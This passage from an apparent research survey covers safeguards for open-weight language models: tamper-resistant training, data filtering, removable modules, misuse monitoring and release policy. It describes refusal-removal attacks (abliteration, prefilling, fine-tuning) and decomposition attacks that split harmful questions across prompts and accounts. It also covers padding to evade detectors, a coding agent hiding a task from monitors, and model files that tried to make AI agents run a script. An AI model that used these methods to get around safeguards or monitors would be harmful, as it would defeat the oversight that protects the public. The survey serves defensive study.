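| Experts in a hosted model | The wording of prompts | Yes, those of a related model | Possibly, by retraining the experts |

A faulty router is the easiest of these to fix, because the operator can remove the weakest model from the pool without retraining anything. Replacing it with a cheap model that refuses harmful requests about as well as the expensive one would keep most of the savings and leave an attacker little to gain from controlling the router. Repairing experts takes new training, and nobody has yet shown that it works on the largest models.

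## Safeguards built into the weights

Developers cannot control downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights at release. Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Others have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and attack it repeatedly during training. In each round they fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, measure how unsafe the copy has become, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

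Let $\text{attack}(\theta)$ be the weights that result from a simulated attack on a model with weights $\theta$. TAR looks for weights that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the model is still safe after the attack. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activations on that text have barely changed. The two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. Without the second term, training could make the model safe by making it produce only noise.

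TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to them. It uses this approximation because calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would alter the result of 64 more training steps takes too much computing.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high prediction error on dangerous material, the model learned to make the error very large for the attacker's first few steps, but the error then fell quickly. Rewarding uncertain predictions worked better and eventually remained effective throughout the simulated attack.

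TAR suppressed dangerous knowledge well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally answers 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly. With TAR, it averaged 35.2% across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, where guessing would score 25%. Models with four other defences recovered to between 61% and 66%. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

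Tamirisa and colleagues claim that TAR resists hundreds of fine-tuning steps, based mostly on the knowledge results. They also report that TAR lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, and that it was less reliable against LoRA-style attacks and some learning rates not used in training.

### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a safeguard that lets an attacker train the model but causes that training to ruin it.

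Suppose $g_a$ is the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and $g_b$ is the gradient of its error on harmless ones. An attacker's training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_a$. For a small step, this changes the error on harmless text by about

$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a, g_b).$$

If the cosine is positive, learning to give harmful answers also improves the model's harmless ones. If it is negative, every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine as negative as possible, by minimising

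$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta\cos(g_a, g_b).$$

$L_{\text{ul}}$ falls as the model's error on harmful answers rises. A higher starting error means the attacker needs more training steps, which can do more damage to the model. $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse, which also turned out to keep its ordinary abilities stable.

The SEAM defence barely affected Llama-2-7B before an attack. The model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% without the defence, and could still learn harmless tasks. It stayed safe under weak attacks. When Wang and colleagues increased the attack's learning rate tenfold, the model became useless, and its average fell below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests.

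Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its average on general tests stays above 30%. When they attacked with kinds of harm that SEAM hadn't trained on, the gentlest attack compromised the model, narrowly passing the harmfulness threshold at 11.7% and leaving the general average at 49.7%. The undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1% under the same attack. The researchers also tried some attacks that included harmless training, but left for future work attacks built specifically to preserve the model's abilities.

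### Outside tests of defended models

Hossain and colleagues included five defended copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in TamperBench, using weights that the defences' developers had published. The defences were TAR; LAT and ReFAT, which train the model under disturbed internal activations; and circuit breaking and a later variant, CRL, which disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful requests.

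None of the safeguards withstood malicious attacks. After these attacks, the undefended model had an average harmfulness of 0.85 and a worst score of 0.88, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the model with CRL. CRL did reduce accidental damage, lowering average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, so some of TAR's apparent safety may just reflect lost ability.

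Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, slightly worse than guessing, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. Four other defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models. These included SDD, which, like SEAM, aims to make harmful fine-tuning degrade the model's answers. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

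### Attacks the defences didn't train for

TAR and SEAM protect a model against harmful fine-tuning, but an attacker can also use abliteration or prefilling. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried both attacks on models they had defended with TAR and SEAM (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). The table shows attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests.

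| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

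According to the study's summary, the two attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Both ends of that range come from abliteration, and the 16% is for a TAR model with only 1 billion parameters. Prefilling had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter models, but Kuo and colleagues used a single generic opening, which Struppek and colleagues had found to be far weaker than the best ones. The TAR model also answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack, so the starting rate wasn't below 10% in every case.

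SEAM fails against abliteration because its trap depends on the attacker following the gradient of harmful examples, and abliteration doesn't use that gradient.

TAR's resistance to abliteration is less clear. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. By this measure, the TAR model answered 33% of HarmBench requests in the main results, but 77% in a second table for what appears to be the same search. In a later experiment with the same base model, its rate on BeaverTails was 83%, compared with 26% earlier. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, so here too some of its resistance may reflect lost ability.

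An attacker wouldn't need all 96 versions. Kuo and colleagues chose ten in advance by testing them on other requests, and those ten achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of the full set.

Their remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), uses TAR's idea of attacking the model during training. At each step, ART abliterates a copy of the model at whichever layer makes the copy most likely to give harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy is less likely to give those answers, while also training the original to refuse. Developers can combine ART with other defences. The next table shows how often attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded on BeaverTails in this experiment, in percent.

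| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67 |

ART made abliteration noticeably less effective but, by itself, did nothing against fine-tuning. Even the best combination let 43% of requests through after one attack and 67% after the other, and an attacker can choose whichever works better. ART also made an otherwise undefended 1-billion-parameter Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

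SEAM's fine-tuning result is surprising because it is only about 3 points better than no defence. The comparison counts harmful answers but doesn't measure how much ability the model lost, so it is an incomplete test of SEAM. Still, a defence that is supposed to leave attackers with a useless model should probably have done better.

### How thousands of steps became hundreds

Developers of tamper-resistant models have often reported that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. But a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them.

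The number of fine-tuning steps doesn't fully measure an attack's strength, because the effect of each step depends partly on the learning rate. If successive steps point in roughly the same direction, 100 steps at ten times the learning rate move the weights about as far as 1,000 steps at the original rate. A safeguard can therefore survive a very long attack with conservative settings but fail quickly against a short one with better settings. The choice of training examples and the number used in each step also matter.

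Developers also tend to test attacks similar to those they trained against. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. Against that attack, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. When they returned to the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, however carefully they had tuned the defence.

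The developers' figures may well be accurate for the attacks they ran, but an outside test that searches for the best attack gives a much closer estimate of what a real attacker can do.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

These defences all try to hide or suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the text and some without documents related to biological threats.

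The filter first searched each document for a list of technical terms. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The strictest version removed all the others, about 8% to 9% of the data. A less strict version, used in the last stage of training, sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored about half of them to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

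O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They were about as capable in general as the unfiltered model.

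The filtered models also withstood much more fine-tuning than earlier defences. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 steps, and describe the resistance as more than ten times that of the best defences applied after training. They compared filtering with circuit breaking and left out TAR, partly because two earlier outside tests had found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and produced garbled text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore any of the filtered knowledge.

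Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A person who can find the right paper may not need a model to explain it. An agent that searches by itself is a greater concern, as is an orchestrator that can send questions to a stronger model.

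The team also tried training models on false information about biological threats, rather than only withholding accurate information. This didn't help, and it often made the filtered models better at the test, perhaps because they learned to recognise plausible answers even from false biology.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Casper overstated the result when the study came out, telling the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The attack text was less than 0.06% the size of the models' training data, and 10,000 steps is not much compute for a model of this size.

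Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the reported 17 hours on two processors covered all four of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. If each run took that long, the cost would be about $170, which makes no practical difference. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, and collecting the text could be the harder part.

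Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, published their own experiment in October 2026. They studied models that predict missing parts of protein sequences, much as language models predict words. Biologists use such models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, for example. Developers often publish the weights and, according to Wei, Siegel and Henderson in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, rely on filtering training data to prevent misuse. Two well-known open models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were trained without large amounts of viral data.

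The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In the largest model, filtering out these proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by an average of 0.124, but left predictions for other proteins unchanged. The effect of filtering grew with model size. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it.

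Most of that effect came from a single family of viruses, the one on which the unfiltered models performed best and so had the most ability to lose. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made mutation predictions worse.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Performance returned almost completely at every size, and the most expensive case cost $47 to $79. The models became very slightly worse at other proteins. Nearly all the missing sequences are public, so an attacker could find them easily. The largest filtered model also recovered 63% of what it had lost on viral proteins when they trained it on harmless mutation data from non-viral ones, although an unfiltered model with the same training was still clearly better.

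Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable against an attacker with modest computing power and the right data. That seems right for protein models of this size, but it is less certain for much larger models, because the computing needed for recovery rose with model size and could eventually become a real obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for less time than usual, and they think longer training would have made the filter's effect larger. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reached a similar conclusion from other tests, finding that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge and that a simple probe could sometimes detect useful signals in a filtered model without fine-tuning.

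Filtering the training data is still the most durable of the defences in this section. An attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes the right data and some skill, rather than bring out knowledge it already has. Thorough removal probably matters, since halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss made little difference.

### Removable modules

A filtered model lacks the removed knowledge no matter who uses it. A developer that also wants a version for vetted virologists has to train a second model, and a third to treat cybersecurity separately. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get all these versions from one training run. Most of the team work at the technology company AE Studio and collaborated with Anthropic.

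Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small groups of extra neurons to each layer of the model, one group for each sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the main part of a layer and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the added modules, the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if a part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main part is always on. The developer sets the other switches, so there is no learned gate as in a mixture-of-experts model.

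When the model trains on a virology paper, it makes its predictions using the main part and the virology module. The virology module always learns from the result, while the rest of the model learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this slightly by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on such text. When the model trains on ordinary text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random module so that the main part works equally well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the model's specialist knowledge of virology.

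Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance hardly changed. Switching the four modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model, which would otherwise take 16 training runs. Adding each subject to a filtered model with LoRA worked about as well, but combining several LoRA modules made all of them worse.

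GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when the training data was poorly labelled. A filter can remove only the documents it recognises, so Roland and colleagues simulated poor labelling by hiding the labels on half the data. They measured performance on deleted subjects with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to reach the same prediction error. A ratio of 1 means the model has lost none of its ability in the subject. The filtered models scored 0.85, because they had learned from the unlabelled sensitive documents, while GRAM scored 0.60. Once a module has begun to specialise in a subject, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from similar text, even when that text is unlabelled.

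A model with a ratio of 0.60 is still far from ignorant of the deleted subjects. Much of its remaining ability is probably general language skill that helps on any subject. The ratio for deleted subjects fell as models grew to 5 billion parameters, but larger models have more general knowledge to draw on. Roland and colleagues point out in an accompanying blog post that the larger models were still better than small ones at the deleted subjects in absolute terms.

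For an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. An attacker would then have to teach the knowledge back to the model, as they would with a model trained on filtered data. The researchers tested this attack with only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover at least part of the knowledge. Because GRAM copies the effect of filtering more cheaply and flexibly, there is little reason to expect it to withstand attack longer than filtering does.

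Nobody yet knows whether GRAM's separation survives the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model.

### What legitimate science loses

The knowledge these methods remove also has legitimate uses. Virology helps people design vaccines as well as pathogens, and a security team needs to understand the attacks it defends against. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. This is probably a bigger problem for cybersecurity than for biology, since finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

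Published tests can easily miss this drawback. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check that their filter had spared harmless biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. That is a reasonable way to test the filter, but it doesn't measure how much less useful the model would be to a medical researcher.

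When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only proteins from viruses that infect humans, they removed 0.11% of their training entries, compared with 4.8% for a broader filter. In a model with 650 million parameters, the narrower filter still had nearly two-thirds of the broader one's effect on viral proteins. Filtering some viral families also had little effect on the model's performance with others. A developer could therefore remove the most worrying material and keep most of the virology data, although vaccine researchers may well care most about the viruses removed.

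Laboratories and attackers can both undo a filter. If restoring a protein model's knowledge of viruses costs $80, the filter hinders honest researchers little, but it doesn't protect much either. Making the filter more expensive for attackers to undo also makes it more expensive for laboratories, unless something else distinguishes them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data, so that recognised laboratories could obtain it but anonymous attackers could not. That might work for new data, but it would do little to restrict sequences that have been public for years.

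GRAM is more useful to scientists when a company hosts the model, because the company can switch on a module for customers it has vetted. With an open release, researchers who need to run the model on their own machines would get the version without the module, unless the developer trusted them with the full version.

TAR, by contrast, makes the model worse for everyone, including people who have nothing to do with biology. Few developers would accept a drop from 45% to 18% on a general test in return for a safeguard that attackers can still defeat.

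### Repairs for accidental damage

Restoring refusals that a company has weakened by accident is much easier than stopping an attacker from removing them, because the company wants the safeguard back and will leave it in place.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi find a direction related to safe behaviour in the original chat model and add it to the weights of fine-tuned versions. This is roughly the reverse of abliteration, which removes such a direction. The patch takes no training, and one patch can serve many models with the same origin. It added about 8.5 points on safety to the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives, more than their average loss, so they ended up safer than the chat model they came from. It hardly changed how often they refused harmless requests. In the Qwen group, safety gains more often came with losses in helpfulness or general ability, so a company would need to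 test the patched model before using it.

Other methods preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning, for example by mixing safety examples into the training data, but only someone who wants to keep the refusals will use them.

The patch has the same limitation. Han and Takahashi designed it so that the model's owner can attach or detach it at will, and they don't claim that it resists an attacker with access to the weights. Developers have several workable ways to protect honest users from accidents, but none of them stops someone who wants to remove the refusals.

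## What model providers, hosts and developers can do

The company that runs a closed model sees every prompt its customers send and can close their accounts. The operator of a site that distributes open-weight models sees what people upload, but not what others do with the models they download. The developer of an open-weight model can test it thoroughly and decide whether to publish it, but loses most of its influence over the model once it is released.

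### Linking queries over time

When an attacker splits a task across several prompts, a filter that judges each prompt separately has little evidence of misuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models to write their cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants make the same requests, so the provider has to look at many requests together.

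This works by combining weak evidence. Suppose one user in 100,000 is preparing an attack, and that person is twice as likely as anyone else to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the odds that a user is preparing an attack to 2 in 100,000, which no provider would act on. Twenty such questions, if independent, multiply the original odds by $2^{20}$, about a million, to roughly 10 to 1.

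A user's questions are rarely independent. A virologist who asks one question about viruses will probably ask twenty. An attacker might be only 1.1 times as likely as other virologists to ask each one, in which case all twenty would raise the odds that the user is an attacker by a factor of less than 7. Attackers are therefore hardest to detect among experts whose honest work most resembles an attack.

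### A benchmark for covert misuse

Brown and colleagues first released their study in June 2025 under the title *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. They had GPT-4.1 turn existing biosecurity questions into thousands of more dangerous ones. They kept only questions that several strong models answered the same way, that safety-trained Claude models refused, and that weak models usually got wrong. About 1% met all three criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions.

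The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that did no better than guessing on its own. It broke each question into harmless-looking ones for a stronger model, then used the replies to choose an answer. When asked the original questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them, so it answered just 1.3% correctly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. With split questions, the attacker got 50.6% right, even though GPT-5 still declined about half of the parts. Splitting had no such advantage against models that seldom refused. Accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 64.7% when it was asked directly, 88.7% under the best jailbreak and 82.0% with split questions.

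The researchers then measured how often a detector rated a part of a refused question as more suspicious than a part of a similar question that the models would answer. Random guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard, a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, scored 60% on split questions and 71% on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised its scores to 76% and 89%.

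Judging users instead of single prompts improved detection. A detector that looks only at a user's latest prompts is easy to defeat with padding. If an attacker follows each relevant question with 100 about cooking, a window of 50 prompts never contains two relevant ones. Brown and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, from histories of up to 400, and had a second model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, detection rose from 71% for single prompts to 86% for users. With the small trained classifier it rose only from 76% to 79%, so the method probably needs a judge that can connect related prompts.

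A detector with a score of 86% still rates an honest user as more suspicious than an attacker 14% of the time, which is far too often for automatic bans. Heavy padding sharply raised false alarms for every detector. The test was harder than real life because the harmless prompts were also biosecurity questions, but easier because the defender had trained on the same kind of prompts the attacker used.

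Later work supports the idea that giving a detector more history is not enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, while one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

### False alarms

A provider can also monitor a model's internal activations while it runs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested probes that do this. Attacks succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful behaviours without monitoring, while at least one successful attack went undetected on 16 when the probes were used.

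The monitor also flagged about 18 of 3,217 honest coding sessions (0.56%). This is a good result, since the longest sessions ran to about a million tokens, with many chances for a false alarm. But a provider with a million such sessions a day would get 5,600 false alarms. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the monitor caught them all, only one alarm in 57 would be real.

Such a monitor is therefore better suited to choosing sessions for closer inspection than to blocking customers. Language models that read whole sessions raised fewer false alarms in the same study, although the two tests differed somewhat. A provider could run the probe on every session, since it takes little compute, and have a language model read only the flagged ones.

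### Attackers with several accounts

All of this assumes the provider knows which prompts come from the same person. In the example above, twenty questions from one account gave odds of 10 to 1. If the attacker spreads them over five accounts, only four come from each account, and the odds for each are 16 to 100,000.

The provider can try to link accounts by their timing, network routes or similar requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that the attack gets through if the provider fails to link the attacker's accounts. But if the provider links strangers' accounts by mistake, their harmless requests can look harmful when combined, and it may block them all.

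*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. The researchers spread attacks by coding agents over several accounts, hid them in a large volume of simulated normal traffic, and looked for them with a monitor that analyzes conversations from many accounts together. The researchers also note that Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign, which had about thirty targets, by combining evidence from separate sessions. However, Anthropic did this only after the attacks had begun.

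Using many accounts makes things harder for the attacker too, since each account may need its own payment details and verification, and switching between accounts can look suspicious. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could make this harder still with stronger identity checks, perhaps building on those banks already have to make.

This would reduce honest customers' privacy. A record of someone's 30 most suspicious prompts takes up little space, but it may include the questions about drugs, illness or the law that they would least like a company to keep, and an identity check attaches their name to those questions. Anthropic's Clio system groups extracts from millions of conversations to look for coordinated abuse and is meant to protect privacy as it does so, but Brown and colleagues note that there are no published figures on how well this works. Closer monitoring also gives people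 a reason to switch to an open-weight model on their own machine, whether they want privacy or have something to hide.

### Testing altered versions before release

Nobody can monitor those private machines, so the developer of an open-weight model has to find out before release what others could make it do. Casper and colleagues want developers to test models after other kinds of tampering as well as fine-tuning. People also prune models (delete some of the weights), quantise them (store the weights less precisely so that they fit on cheaper hardware) and merge them with other models, and earlier studies found that each can weaken safeguards.

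No developer can try every combination, so Casper and colleagues also want research into which attacks a test must include and which are redundant. They want better ways to compare attackers' effort, because some studies measure it in training steps and others in tokens or computing power. They warn that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that do well only on the usual measures.

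The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI published in November 2026, turns similar ideas into a procedure. Developers attack their own model, give outside auditors full access to the weights, and compare the result with what attackers can already get elsewhere. They repeat the affected tests after any important change to the model or its release. They then put the model in one of three zones:

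| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even for versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restricts access or releases in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyber or biological risk | Suspends the release |

The framework holds open-weight models to a stricter standard than closed ones. A dangerous skill might be acceptable in a closed model because the provider can check users' identities and cut off their access, but the same skill might not be acceptable in an open-weight model.

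The framework's weakness is that its zones have no measurable boundaries of their own for open-weight models. Developers are supposed to make an overall judgement based on what the model can do, who might misuse it, where it will run and how well society could cope. The framework allows for different developers reaching different conclusions about the same model, so a company that wants to publish its model could probably find a way to classify it as green.

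Worst-case testing has wide support in principle. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include it among the priorities of the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Developers could go further and publish how hard it was to remove their own model's refusals. Refusals are almost always fairly easy to remove from current models, so the decision to release a model's weights should depend mainly on what the model can do without refusals.

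### Releasing in stages

A developer can give a few people access to a model before publishing its weights. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened it to customers through an API, and finally published the weights. The framework that Z.ai co-wrote presents this staged release as a practical example.

Delaying a release helps only if defenders use the time, for instance by using the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. Z.ai's two-week delay was short for this, especially as many organisations take longer than that to install an existing fix. Thinking Machines Lab suggests widening access only when the evidence supports it, but quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

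One possible stage of a release is to let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would then have reason not to block harmful training data, because it would want to see what people would try with the open weights. It could study the results before deciding whether to publish the weights.

Another option is to publish most of the model's layers and keep the rest on a server. Users could then run much of the model themselves, but every new token would need an exchange with the server. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, a 1,000-token answer would take 50 seconds longer. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, particularly if there are only a few. Publishing the model in encrypted form would avoid some of these problems, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and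 the leading models have thousands of times more.

The last option is to withhold the weights. Because release can't be undone, waiting makes sense when the risk is unclear. The protection lasts only until someone else publishes an equally capable model, which may take just months at the current pace.

### What hosting sites can remove

Once a model is public, the site that hosts it controls who can find it easily. Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an 11 November article on the news site Transformer, reported that in July more than 6,500 of these models had tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". That is well under 1% of the total, and some are probably versions of the same model, but the count excludes unrestricted models without such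 tags.

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to generate malicious code, according to the archived policy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face can remove such content and suspend the accounts behind it.

The word "designed" makes the rule hard to apply, because a model without refusals can write malware even if nobody built it for that. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber work. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader remained available to anyone who accepted its conditions, as did other people's models marketed for the same purpose. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one.

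Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, which covers abuses such as non-consensual sexual images, GitHub judges a project by its context, including its configuration, marketing and documentation. With a similar rule, model hosts could catch models that advertise a criminal use, but an uploader can rewrite a description in minutes. Testing the models themselves would be more reliable. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. Such checks could help a site recognise a renamed copy, but running them on thousands of large models would be expensive.

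### Why removal doesn't recall copies

Each download is a complete copy that works without further contact with the site, so it still works after the site removes the model. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a malware case from November in which Hugging Face disabled five malicious model pages, most of which promised uncensored or abliterated models. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three tried to make AI agents download and run a script. One of the files was still available from another service, Ollama, where it had 173 downloads, and people who already had the files kept them.

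Users also move models between sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users re-uploaded more than 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them. Even if every unrestricted copy of a language model disappeared, anyone with the official weights could make a new one.

Removal can still deter people who lack the skill or patience to do that. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. Some criminals don't need to download anything, because they can pay for a service that runs on someone else's model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of 212 cases that identified eight language models, some of them uncensored,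 behind malicious services. Companies that rent out computing power or run models for others may therefore be able to stop some misuse that hosting sites can't.

### Legitimate uses of unrestricted models

Security staff need to write and test attacks on the systems they are responsible for, so a model that refuses this work is of little use to them. Even safety testers have this problem, as SaferAI found with Claude Opus 4.7. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Woodward accepts this defensive use, though he worries about free distribution.

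Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the refusal-removal tool Heretic, says most demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann has an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have good figures on who downloads these models or why. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, because developers lose control of a model once they release it.

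Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, would like something between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions. Hadetskyi and colleagues attempted this with their edit to Kimi K2, but it weakened refusals well beyond cybersecurity. Giving vetted professionals a less restricted hosted model is more practical for now, though it doesn't help those who can't send their data to another company.

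### The dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, many technology companies signed a letter in support of open weights. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on such models and didn't want one. It said open-weight models are a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities, and argued that a ban on business use wouldn't stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

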